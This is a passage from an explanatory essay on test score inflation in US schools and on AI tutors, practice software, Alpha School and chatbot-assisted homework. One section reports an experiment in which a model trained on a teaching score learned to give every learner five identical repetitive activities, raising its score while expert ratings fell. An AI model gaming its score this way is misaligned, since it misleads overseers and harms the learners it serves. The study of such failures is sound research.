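Official scores fell by half a school year when the test changed and then recovered fully. But on the old test, the schools' scores had fallen by about four months since 1986. With up-to-date averages for both tests, the schools scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one. Outdated averages made a difference of only a month or two. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, and one scored more than three years lower.

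The children had not necessarily become worse at mathematics since 1986, because that year's score was probably inflated too, and the inflation disappeared once teachers stopped preparing pupils for that test. The reading results were less clear. Scores fell by eight months when the district changed tests and hardly recovered, and by 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

To check whether pupils had not tried because the test did not count, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the current test, with different questions of the same design and no consequences. Their median scores were within a month of their official ones. The researchers also wrote a test of the same content in other formats, such as open-ended questions, and used two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. Pupils scored seven months lower on this test than on the official one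 in mathematics, and three months lower in reading.

### Pressure or poor security

Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, argues that lax security, not high stakes, causes score inflation. All but one of the tests in Cannell's survey carried no official consequences for pupils, teachers or schools, yet their scores were inflated. The district that Koretz and colleagues studied had no formal sanctions either.

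Koretz agrees about the sanctions, but considers them unimportant so long as teachers feel strong pressure to raise scores. This part of the dispute is largely about the meaning of "high stakes". The facts that both accept show that scores can become inflated in a system that does little more than publish them. The 1991 study cannot show whether adding sanctions makes inflation worse, because it compared different tests, not different levels of pressure.

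Phelps's claim about security is easier to check. Using Cannell's data, Phelps estimated inflation from how far each state's results were above the national midpoint, adjusted for its pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a low-stakes federal test. Estimated inflation averaged 10.6 percentage points in states with lax security, 9.7 with moderate security and 8.9 with tight security. But it averaged 11.4 points in states that had some high-stakes testing and 8.2 in states that had none. This larger difference counts against Phelps's view. The groups contained between five and 13 states, so neither comparison is strong evidence. The scores also came from the low-stakes commercial tests, even in states that ran a separate high-stakes examination, so they don't measure inflation on the high-stakes examinations.

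The parallel form in the 1991 study tests the security explanation better. If teachers had seen the official questions and taught the answers, their pupils should have done worse on different questions of the same design. They did no worse, although having recently taken the official test may have helped them a little. This suggests that most of the score inflation in that district came from preparing for a type of test, and little from leaked questions.

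Phelps also doubts that coaching has much effect. He cites a 1990 review by Betsy Becker, which found that preparation courses for the SAT, the American college admission test, raised scores by only 0.09 standard deviations (SD) on the verbal part and 0.16 on mathematics. In the 1991 district, the median pupil who took both mathematics tests scored at the 67th national percentile on the current test and the 51st on the old one, a gap of roughly 0.4 SD. A school has its pupils all year, compared with a few weeks for an SAT course, and can change what it teaches as well as how it drills them. If test-taking tricks add as little as Becker found, reallocation probably accounts for much of the larger gap.

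In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a hostile review of Koretz's book *The Testing Charade*, Phelps argues that low-stakes tests are too unreliable to check high-stakes ones. This is a fair objection to the tests Cannell studied, which schools gave to their own pupils and could mark themselves. It doesn't apply to NAEP, since Phelps accepts that NAEP staff give it under tight security. An audit test therefore needs to be independently run as well as low-stakes.

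### A better test in Kentucky

Many reformers of the time blamed the tests themselves. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that early studies found teachers did not spend time on higher-order thinking when tests covered only simple skills. The reformers hoped that if a test required writing and reasoning, teaching to it would be good teaching.

Kentucky tried this in the 1990s. Its new tests replaced the usual multiple-choice questions with essays, practical tasks and collected classwork (Education Week, 1995). Teachers across the state could share millions of dollars in bonuses if results improved, and schools could face outside intervention if they did not (Education Week, 1998). The legislature required the tests to follow NAEP's specifications, which made NAEP an unusually fair check on them.

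Koretz reports that after two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about 0.75 SD on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, mathematics gains in the fourth and eighth grades were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. This is an extreme case. According to a 2026 estimate, state gains usually exceed NAEP gains by only about 0.05 SD every two years.

Kentucky's teachers also doubted the early gains. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, they credited the gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. Some of the effect of familiarity may have been harmless, because pupils who had never seen such tasks probably scored below their true ability in the first year, and part of the later rise would have corrected for that. But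 a new format also gives schools more to coach. Kentucky shows that replacing multiple choice with richer tasks does not by itself prevent score inflation.

### The Texas gains of the 1990s

In the 1990s Texas rated its schools with an earlier test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), and scores rose so fast that people called it the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 SD among white pupils and 0.15 SD among black and Hispanic pupils, close to the improvement in the rest of the country. On TAAS, gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 SD across groups.

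The gap between white and black pupils in Texas was also smaller on TAAS than on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, the NAEP gap was about one standard deviation in 1998 and had widened slightly since 1994, while the TAAS gap was about half as large and shrinking. One likely reason is that teachers in low-scoring schools, where many pupils were black or Hispanic, did more test preparation than teachers elsewhere. Another is that TAAS was too easy for some pupils, who were already near full marks and could not improve much.

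Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that do well on one test normally do well on others, and the school-level correlations among the three outside tests, two in science and one in mathematics, ran from 0.71 to 0.88. But the correlation between a school's average on TAAS mathematics and its average on the outside mathematics test was 0.02, compared with a moderate 0.46 among individual pupils. A school's TAAS average was therefore no guide to its average on the other test, even though Texas was using such results to judge schools. One would expect this pattern if some schools had much more inflation than others. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, however, and Klein and colleagues declined to generalise from them.

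TAAS had new questions every year, but they looked much like the previous year's, which the state had released. Teachers also gave the test to their own pupils, which is the security weakness Phelps complains of, so the comparison with NAEP cannot separate narrow teaching from tampering.

Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared NAEP and TAAS question by question. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain why scores had risen faster on TAAS. In the fourth grade, differences in the skills and formats that the tests covered did explain it, which fits reallocation and coaching well. They did not explain the eighth-grade trend, whose cause remains unknown and could include altered answer sheets or changes in which pupils took the test.

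### Real gains in mathematics

Some of the Texas miracle was real. The state's fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 SD from 1992 to 1996, depending on the group of pupils, which was well above the national rise. TAAS exaggerated the improvement, but fourth-graders in 1996 had learned more mathematics than those in 1992.

Something similar happened across the country after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2009) compared states that already had their own accountability systems with states where the law introduced one. If accountability raises learning, NAEP scores should have improved more in the second group, relative to each group's earlier trend. Fourth-grade mathematics scores did, by about a fifth of an SD by 2007. There was also some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics,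 mainly among weaker pupils, but no sign of improvement in reading.

This is probably the best evidence for test-based accountability, because schools had no reason to prepare for NAEP. It holds only if nothing else changed differently in the two groups of states. Fourth-grade mathematics is also much the same everywhere, so practice for a state test may have helped directly with NAEP questions. Even then, the pupils could do mathematics on a test nobody had coached them for, which is the kind of gain the law was meant to produce.

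Phelps also cites the economist John Bishop, who found that pupils in places with high-stakes graduation examinations did better on separate, low-stakes tests than pupils elsewhere, even several years before graduation. Phelps's own review of more than 800 studies found that testing mostly helps pupils learn. These results are compatible with score inflation. Pressure can lead teachers both to work harder on fractions and to drill the type of fraction question the state test uses most often, so that learning rises but scores rise faster. This seems to be roughly what happened in fourth-grade mathematics, while in reading the pressure of No Child Left Behind produced no measurable gain in learning.

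### New York's predictable questions

Teachers can narrow their lessons to the test only if they can predict what it will contain. Rebecca Holcombe, Jennifer Jennings and Koretz studied how predictable the New York and Massachusetts mathematics tests were between 2006 and 2008. According to Koretz's summary of their results, New York's eighth-grade test covered 58 percent of the state's standards over the three years, while the Massachusetts test covered 90 percent of its own.

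New York also tested some standards much more often than others. In four years it tested one eighth-grade standard, on the angles a line makes when it crosses parallel lines, six times. It never tested another, on representing numerical information through arithmetic, algebra and graphs. A teacher who noticed this had good reason to spend more time on angles.

Even within a standard, the questions followed patterns. One standard covered percentages in everyday uses such as tax, discounts and interest. Over five years, 11 of the 12 questions on it gave a starting amount and a percentage, and asked pupils to multiply the two and, in some cases, add the result to the starting amount or subtract it. Pupils could learn to do this mechanically by looking for words such as "total" and "new", but they might be lost if asked what percentage discount brings an $80 coat down to $60.

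Scientific notation was easier still. Over four years, four of the five questions on comparing numbers in this form listed four numbers and asked which was largest. Given 4.1 × 10³, 9.7 × 10², 2.8 × 10³ and 6.0 × 10¹, a pupil can find the two with the highest exponent, 3, and choose the one with the larger number in front. The pupil gets the right answer but may not know that 4.1 × 10³ means 4,100.

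None of this shows that teachers took advantage of the patterns, but Jennings and Jonathan Bearak found evidence that they did. Pupils' scores improved more on questions about standards that had carried many marks in earlier years. Reallocation should produce this result, although some of those standards may have deserved the extra attention.

One of Phelps's main objections to Koretz is that most tests based on a state's standards have at least one question on every standard, so they cover the whole domain rather than sample it. New York's tests plainly did not, and the Texas fourth-grade mathematics test, which has fewer questions than standards, cannot unless some questions cover more than one. Even a question on every standard would leave room for narrowing, as the percentage questions show. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues more generally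 that matching a test to the standards is not enough to protect it. Phelps replies to complaints about predictable questions that good question writers avoid patterns and that states should hire better ones, which in practice is close to what Koretz wants.

States have reasons to keep tests predictable. Adapting an old question costs less than inventing a new one, and teachers and parents protest when a test with serious consequences contains surprises. Similar questions also make it easier to compare results from year to year, so testing companies have put considerable effort into producing near-copies, including with software. AI could make tests more or less predictable. A language model can write thousands of versions of the same percentage question, but it could also make it much cheaper to write questions that test percentages in many different ways.

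### What House Bill 8 could change in Texas

In 2025, Texas legislators restricted some of this preparation by passing House Bill 8, which limits how many practice tests schools can give. From 2027–28, the law will also replace the annual STAAR test with three shorter ones spread over the year, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I*. The new tests will be adaptive, so a pupil's answers will determine which questions come next. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic nominee for governor, criticised the law for increasing the number of tests.

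Adaptive testing could help. Klein and colleagues recommended it for Texas in 2000, using computer tests that draw on banks of thousands of questions. When pupils see different questions, a leaked paper helps them less, and the tests can cover much more of the subject across a school than any one pupil's test does. The strongest pupils also get harder questions, so fewer of them score too near the maximum to show improvement.

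But an adaptive test mainly adjusts the difficulty of the questions, which doesn't make them less predictable. If the bank contains 1,000 percentage questions and nearly all of them give a starting amount and a percentage, a class can prepare for all 1,000 by learning New York's two patterns. The protection depends on how varied the bank's topics are and how varied the ways of presenting them are. The new tests are also shorter, so each pupil will probably answer fewer questions at a sitting.

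The limit on practice tests should free some hours for teaching. It will do less to change the lessons themselves, because teachers can still set exercises that look like test questions. The law also creates two official tests earlier in the year. Bob Popinski of the education nonprofit Raise Your Hand Texas told the station that these will not count towards a school's rating, which will still depend on the end-of-year test. Teachers could use them to find out what their pupils have not understood, or to get pupils used to the format.

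Changing the test will also make Texas scores harder to interpret. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, mathematics scores fell when the district adopted a new test and recovered within three years, while results on the old test showed no such recovery. Koretz notes that the patterns in a new test may take two or three rounds to become apparent, so inflation on the Texas tests should be low at first and could then grow. If scores drop in 2028 and climb until 2031, neither change will prove that children are learning more or less than before. Texas could check by giving the old STAAR questions to a sample of its schools, as the researchers did with the district's old test in 1990.

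## AI tutors and practice software built around a score

A teacher who narrows lessons to a test has to work out which topics recur and what each pupil should practise next. Software can do both for every pupil in a school, but its designers first have to choose its goal.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program for teaching Python programming. The program estimates each pupil's starting level, speed of learning and highest achievable level. It revises these estimates after every exercise, using the number of serious attempts the pupil made and the quality of the pupil's conversation with a chatbot tutor. It then simulates many sequences of exercises at four levels of difficulty and sets the first exercise from the sequence with the highest predicted performance. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted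 the exercises from lecture slides and earlier practice problems, and teaching assistants edited the drafts.

What a program like this teaches depends on how its designers define "performance". Suppose ten minutes on angles would raise a pupil's chance of answering an angles question correctly by 10 percentage points, while ten minutes on graphs would raise the chance on a graphs question by 30 points. A program designed to teach the whole subject, with equal weight on both topics, will assign graphs. But if it is designed to raise marks on a test with five marks for angles and none for graphs, ten minutes on angles is worth half a mark and ten minutes on graphs is worth nothing, so the program may never assign graphs. New York's tests had gaps of this kind. The exercises would also narrow if the model writing them used old state tests instead of lecture slides.

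### A tutor trained to raise its teaching score

Developers can also score the teaching itself and train the tutor to raise that score. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tried this in an experiment, published in October 2026 as *The learner who does not learn*. Their score measured adaptive teaching, or how well a tutor fits its lessons to the learner.

They wrote descriptions of 2,000 imaginary learners, including what each one knew, what they wanted to learn and what support they had. An AI tutor planned five activities for each learner. For each activity, it chose one of four options for each of five features: the complexity of the content, the type of task, the amount of support, the way the learner would take part and the approach to the subject. Tables based on theories of learning gave every choice a value between −1 and +1 for that learner, and the plan's score was the average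 of its 25 values.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged +0.29. The researchers picked its 30 lowest-scoring plans to correct. They could not retrain Gemini because Google keeps its inner workings private, so they trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to produce the highest-scoring plan possible for each of 589 cases, including those 30. Then 31 graduate students with education degrees rated how well plans suited the learner on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the original plans first and the corrected ones several weeks later, without knowing which had changed.

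| Plans | Score before | Score after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lowest-scoring, corrected | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 highest-scoring, left alone | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The corrected plans got worse because of how the score combines separate decisions. Suppose that, for a certain beginner, step-by-step guidance is worth 0.6, lighter support 0.3 and coaching 0. A good tutor might give step-by-step guidance in the first two activities, lighter support in the next two and coaching in the last, as the learner becomes more independent. That plan averages 0.36, while giving step-by-step guidance all five times averages 0.6. Each option is valued as if the learner were still the same beginner in the fifth activity, so any change from the best single option lowers the average. More accurate values would not solve this, because one option would still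 usually have the highest value.

In every plan, the trained model made the same five choices for all five activities, as the score rewarded it for doing. It did the same for 200 learners who were not in its training data, and its average score on them was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the untrained version. It assigned all 200 repetitive practice as their type of task, whatever they already knew. The score for task type fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four choices hid the loss in the average.

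The researchers also rescored the plans, assuming that the learner makes progress between activities. The corrected plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, but the plans that the raters liked less still scored slightly higher. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend that anyone who publishes a score for tutors also publish an example of a perfect-scoring answer. Here, that example would have been five identical activities, which would have revealed the problem before any training. A school buying practice software could similarly ask its supplier what a year of lessons would look like if the program were perfectly optimised for its target.

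The experiment is better evidence about the score than about the size of the harm. The training answers were already fully repetitive, so the model predictably learned to repeat itself, and a gentler method might have stopped earlier. The trained model also copied nearly all its explanations from a bank of 100 stock phrases, which made the plans less personal, and the raters may also have disliked that. Repetition clearly mattered to some of them, since ratings averaged 2.2 when raters complained about it and 3.2 when they did not. Nobody rated plans from the untrained Qwen model, although its plans closely matched Gemini's in score and variety.

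The paper concludes that a valid measure can be unsafe to optimise. This is probably true, but the ratings do not show that this measure was valid. Before any training, raters liked the lowest-scoring plans as much as the highest-scoring ones. They gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, so they may have missed real differences, but the score may also never have captured what they valued.

### Trials with real pupils

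Since the learners were imaginary, the experiment could not measure learning. Several randomised trials have measured it in real pupils and students, and generally found that AI tutoring helped. Their results are more convincing when the final test differed more from the material the pupils had practised.

Medly is an AI program that comes close to test preparation for GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at 16. It sets exam-style questions and marks pupils' written answers against the exam boards' criteria. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 929 science pupils to use Medly or do their usual revision for half an hour a week over four weeks. On a test worth 35 marks, the Medly group averaged 13.95 and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD.

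The test questions were new but in the GCSE style that the Medly group had practised, so some of the gain may reflect better exam technique, such as knowing which phrases earn marks. But a pupil who learns to explain each step of photosynthesis has learned some science, even if the mark scheme prompted it. A science test in an unfamiliar format could separate gains in exam technique from gains in scientific knowledge. In addition, 33 percent of the comparison group and 28 percent of the Medly group missed the final test, which could have biased the result in either direction.

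Chung and colleagues tested their Python course for five months in ten high schools in Taipei. All the pupils had the same lessons and chatbot, but half did the exercises in a fixed order, while software chose the exercises for the other half. Among the 770 pupils whose results counted, those with exercises chosen by the software scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam. The exam was part of the course, so the result is weak evidence about programming skill more broadly, but external graders marked it and pupils took it without AI.

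A trial by the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested pupils on problems a step further from the practice material. The 165 pupils, from five British secondary schools, used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Google's model drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors checked each one, approving about three-quarters with almost no changes. These pupils were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems in the next topic than pupils with human tutors alone. What they learned therefore carried over to another topic, although still on the same platform.

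In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) studied an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils, typically aged 15, worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for up to 18 hours over six weeks, while teachers kept them on task. A test written for the programme covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Pupils who won places by lottery scored 0.31 SD higher on the whole test than those who did not, and about 0.23 SD higher on the English questions.

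The same pupils also took their school's regular end-of-year English exam, which covered the whole year's work, and the gain there was 0.21 SD. If the programme had mostly taught them to handle its own test, the gain should have been much smaller on the broader exam. The trial is weaker evidence about AI itself, because lottery winners got extra hours of supervised English as well as a chatbot, and some of the benefit might have come from the extra hours.

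Gains do not always carry over so well. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested an AI assistant that suggests replies to human tutors. Pupils whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master the session's topic. But a rough calculation in the paper suggests that a full year would add only 0.024 standard deviations on Measures of Academic Progress (MAP), a broad test used in many American schools. The two results are in different units, and the researchers had not designed the trial to measure MAP results, so this is only a hint that the benefit shrinks on a test less closely tied to the tutoring.

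General-purpose chatbots can help students learn even when they aren't designed around a test. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, both times without AI. They had no past questions to imitate, so coaching probably doesn't explain the gains. The gains lasted better among students who asked the chatbot for explanations than among those who had it write for them.

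None of these trials compared pupils' results on an official high-stakes test with their results on an audit test. The Nigerian trial comes closest, but its regular exam was a school exam, not an independent check on an official score. The trials show that AI tutoring can produce real learning, but they don't show whether AI test practice inflates scores more than practice booklets did. Several also used models from 2024, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

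It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires AI. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* describes a 2025 review of 28 studies with nearly 5,000 school pupils, which found that intelligent tutoring programs generally helped but had almost no advantage over simpler software that also made pupils work actively.

### Alpha School's results on one test

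Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, is built around teaching software. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic work in an app called TimeBack, and adults called guides motivate them but do not plan lessons. Fees reach $75,000 a year. Alpha's main public evidence of success is its pupils' results on MAP, an adaptive test of subjects such as reading and mathematics.

Alpha School's *Alpha’s Mid-Year Report Card Is In. Here’s What the Data Actually Says* reports that the average pupil scored at about the 99th national percentile in nearly every grade and subject in winter 2026. The school's principal gave the data to two AI models, Gemini and Claude, and asked how Alpha compared with the country's most elite private schools. Their answers make up the published analysis.

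Andrew McEachin, a researcher who helped develop MAP, told Scientific American that the scores may reflect "who's attending the school, not the experience of the kid attending". MAP measures what children can do in reading or mathematics, but it cannot separate the school's effect from those of family, earlier schooling or motivation. Children whose parents can pay Alpha's fees would probably score well at many other schools.

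Alpha's analysis also reports growth percentiles, which compare each child's progress with that of children who started at the same level, and most of these are high too. A school cannot get high growth percentiles just by admitting children who already score well, so these figures answer the simplest version of the objection. But two children with the same score in September may progress at different rates because of their families or their own ambition. Libby Hills, who runs an education research firm, made a similar point to Krudy and Miller in *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*. She noted that Alpha reported the figures itself, that they covered only part of a year and that the comparisons adjusted only for autumn scores.

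Alpha's best-known claim is that its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others. Piper (2026) explains the calculation in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*. Alpha divides a pupil's gain on MAP by the typical gain of pupils in the same grade with the same starting score, so a third-grader who gains 14 points instead of the usual 7 has "2x growth". For older pupils, the typical gain can be close to zero. A ninth-grader who reads at the 90th percentile has an expected gain of only 0.23 points from autumn to spring, so a gain of 2 points, which could easily be luck, counts as almost 9x growth.

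According to an Alpha parent whom Piper cites, the school averages these multiples across pupils. If one pupil makes the expected gain of 7 points and the ninth-grader gains 2, their average is about 4.9x, but their combined gain of 9 points is only about 1.2 times the expected total. Alpha also offers pupils large prizes for doing well on MAP, so they may try harder on the test than the pupils elsewhere whose results set the norms. MAP would be a reasonable audit test in a school where little depended on the scores, but Alpha treats those scores as the target.

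Even on this measure, many pupils fall short. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports that only 42 percent of pupils met the 2x goal in both reading and mathematics, according to internal data that the New York Times reviewed. Among private-school pupils who started in the bottom half nationally in mathematics, 37 percent met the goal in that subject. These figures would be impressive if the gains were real, since by definition only about half of pupils nationally exceed 1x, but they are well below what Alpha promises parents.

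State tests offer a partial check because some publicly funded schools have used Alpha's software. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica examined two of them. An Alpha leader told Texas officials that 50 to 60 percent of pupils at Texas Preparatory School, a charter school in Austin, were passing state exams after it adopted the software. State data show that the share passing rose from 19 to 21 percent, while the share at grade level fell from 10 percent to zero. Alpha's leaders had predicted that 65 percent of pupils at a new charter school in Arizona would be proficient in English and 60 percent in mathematics after a year, but the preliminary results were 28 and 10 percent.

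These results refute the predictions, but they don't show that the software failed to teach. Texas Preparatory was already facing closure, and nobody knows how the Arizona pupils would have done elsewhere. McEachin's warning about selection applies to bad results as well as good ones. Piper calls the growth scores bogus but thinks some children learn more at Alpha than they would in a conventional school, though probably not because of the apps.

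### From vouchers to Houston's public schools

In June 2025 the Texas State Board of Education voted 10 to 3 to reject Alpha's application to open a charter school. Among other concerns, board members doubted the large test gains that Alpha presented. Alpha then gained access to public money through the state's new voucher programme, which helps families pay for private schooling. The comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, runs the programme and checks that a school operates in Texas, is accredited, has been open for two years and gives an annual standardised test. The Texas Tribune found that most of Alpha's more than 30 virtual and in-person campuses in Texas were accepted. The board's doubts about Alpha's scores did not affect the decision, because the rules require a school to give a test but not to achieve any particular result.

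Public schools have also begun to use the software. *Texas’ Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the state education commissioner, Mike Morath, supported the charter application and that his agency later helped arrange pilots. At least three Texas districts now use the software. Arshad says more than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina use it.

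Houston's pilot began in August 2026 at two elementary schools, Gregg and Clemente Martinez. *Two Houston ISD elementary campuses will pilot Alpha School's AI-powered education program*, a notice from the Texas teachers' association ATPE, says the pilot is for pupils who score above 60 percent in reading and mathematics. Comparing these pupils with their schoolmates would therefore make the software look better than it is. Both schools are also adopting a new district model with practical, AI-focused afternoon lessons, as Defender Network reports, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of two reforms.

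The district could get a much clearer answer by drawing lots among the eligible pupils and comparing the winners with the losers on both MAP and STAAR. MAP should be a fairer measure in public schools, which lack the prizes that Alpha gives at its private campuses. There would still be pressure to raise MAP scores, because the superintendent, Mike Miles, has used MAP gains as evidence that the district's wider reforms are working. If pupils using the software gained more than the others on MAP but not on STAAR, the district would have reason to suspect that they had mainly learned to do well on MAP.

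Even a gain on both tests could be due to extra practice time. Miles told the New York Times that pupils had spent longer on Alpha's apps than planned, which took time from other activities. A child who does more mathematics will probably improve with or without AI, and neither test would measure what the child missed.

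## Work done by AI and counted as achievement

A chatbot can do the homework and essays that count towards course grades and credits, which in turn affect a school's graduation and readiness rates. In the Texas example, those two rates made up 60 percent of the school's mark for Student Achievement. Pupils can meet the readiness standard in several ways that involve coursework, including online college-preparation courses such as Texas College Bridge, which Houston has used. Texas pupils must also pass supervised state tests to graduate, with some exceptions, but most states no longer have an exit exam.

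Suppose homework and a supervised exam each count for half of a course grade, and the pass mark is 60. A pupil who gets 60 for homework and 50 in the exam averages 55 and fails. If a chatbot does the homework, the pupil might get 90 for it but only 40 in the exam, having practised less. The average is then 65, so the pupil passes and the school's graduation rate may rise, although the pupil has learned less.

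### Credits before chatbots

Schools could award credit for very little learning long before AI. Credit recovery lets pupils who failed a course earn the credit another way, usually through a shorter course and often online. In December 2015 the Los Angeles school district found that only 54 percent of its seniors were on course to graduate under tougher new requirements. The Los Angeles Times reported that the district put many of them through credit recovery, much of it online, and that by August the district estimated 75 percent had graduated. Some of those pupils probably needed only one or two credits and worked hard for them. But a graduation rate doesn't measure how much anyone learned in those eight months.

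The evidence from Washington, D.C., is firmer because outsiders checked the records. In 2017 Ballou High School drew praise when all its graduates were accepted to college. The broadcasters WAMU and NPR then found that half of them had missed more than three months of school that year. The city's education office hired the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal to examine the whole district. The firm reported in 2018 that 937 of the district's 2,758 graduates in 2017, or 34 percent, had received diplomas with the help of rule violations. Some had missed too many classes to pass, and others had taken credit recovery improperly, for example without first failing the regular course.

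After the district began to enforce its rules, the graduation rate fell from about 73 percent to about 69 percent. That is much less than the audit might suggest, so many pupils who would once have graduated in breach of the rules probably met the requirements when they had to. Washington ran much of its credit recovery as evening classes, so online courses were not the main problem. School staff awarded the credits, and the district judged their schools partly by how many pupils graduated. Teachers described pressure to pass pupils who had barely attended.

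### High practice marks and no gain in the exam

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how practising mathematics with AI affected nearly a thousand Turkish high school pupils' performance once they no longer had it. Some pupils practised without AI, some used a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used an AI tutor that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. They all then took an exam without AI.

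Pupils with the plain chatbot got 48 percent higher marks in practice than those without AI, but 17 percent lower marks in the exam. The researchers concluded that pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Pupils with the guarded tutor got 127 percent higher marks in practice, and according to PsyPost their exam results were statistically the same as those of pupils without AI.

The guarded tutor prevented the harm but did not measurably improve exam results. A school that saw only the practice marks would have concluded that the tutor had more than doubled what its pupils could do. Marks for assisted work can therefore mislead a school even when the AI does no harm.

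### Word problems, graphs and supervision

A larger but less direct study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of problem using records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program with more than four million students a year. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Chatbots were much less useful for graphing problems because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. A general change in students' ability or study habits should affect both kinds.

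After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, students began to spend less time on word problems relative to graphing problems, and the gap grew for nearly three years. By late 2025, the relative time spent on word problems had fallen by 31 percent in high school courses, 27 percent in college courses and 9 percent in middle school. It had not detectably changed in fifth grade, where children work less independently. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that older students' time per word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three.

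More than 400 colleges also use an ALEKS test to place new students in mathematics courses, which some students take under supervision and others take alone. The time spent on word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graphing problems in unsupervised tests but did not change in supervised ones. Students had evidently not become faster at word problems in general, so the obvious explanation for the drop is outside help.

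To find out whether students had also learned less, Rismanchian and colleagues checked whether the students' answers were correct. They used only questions that the program had assigned at random, about one in 30, because it chooses the others to suit each student. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graphing problems, fell by 25 percent in supervised tests but rose by 85 percent in unsupervised tests.

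FutureEd reports the supervised result as a drop from about 80 percent correct to about 60 percent and calls this a 25 percent reduction in the odds, but those figures do not agree. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so 80 percent correct means odds of 4 to 1. Reducing those odds by 25 percent gives 3 to 1, or 75 percent correct. A drop to 60 percent would mean odds of 1.5 to 1, a reduction of more than 60 percent. The preprint's estimate is the 25 percent reduction in the odds, so the share of students answering correctly would fall by about five percentage points, not 20, on a question that 80 percent used to get right.

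Even this smaller loss is uncertain. The estimate rests on 6,698 answers, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 percent to one of 44 percent. It also assumes that the effect grew steadily after ChatGPT's release. When the researchers modelled a single step down instead, they estimated a fall of 18 percent, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

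Rismanchian and colleagues also could not see whether anyone used AI, and their data on study time and on test answers came from different groups of students. A decline in reading could have made word problems harder without affecting graph questions, and many of these students had been at school during the pandemic. The researchers argue that no other explanation they can identify fits the whole pattern, including the opposite result in unsupervised tests. But weaker reading could have lowered the supervised scores while chatbots raised the unsupervised ones. Evidence against this explanation is that results on word problems and graph questions had followed similar trends from 2020 until ChatGPT appeared. The evidence that students use AI when unsupervised is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much it has reduced their knowledge.

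ALEKS estimates which topics students have mastered from their answers. If they paste in a chatbot's answers, the program may record progress they have not made and move them on to material they are not ready for. A school or college that counts completed topics would then credit students with some of the chatbot's work. The study that points out this weakness has five authors, four of whom work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

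They suggest setting more problems that AI cannot easily do, but call the boundary between what it can and cannot easily do "a moving target". Graphing problems were safer largely because a chatbot could not operate the web page. AI agents can now control a browser, so this protection is unlikely to last, and graphing problems will become less useful as a comparison for future research.

### Homework and exams in one Chinese county

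By far the largest estimated losses come from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a study of 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. In June 2025, about 80 percent of the pupils reported that they had used generative AI, and said when they had first done so. The researchers compared the change in each user's marks after they started with the change over the same months among pupils who never started.

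Six to ten months after pupils began using AI, their homework marks were 18 percent higher and their average time on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Exam marks fell more among pupils who reported more use, from 5 percent for those who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30 percent for those who used it for at least five hours.

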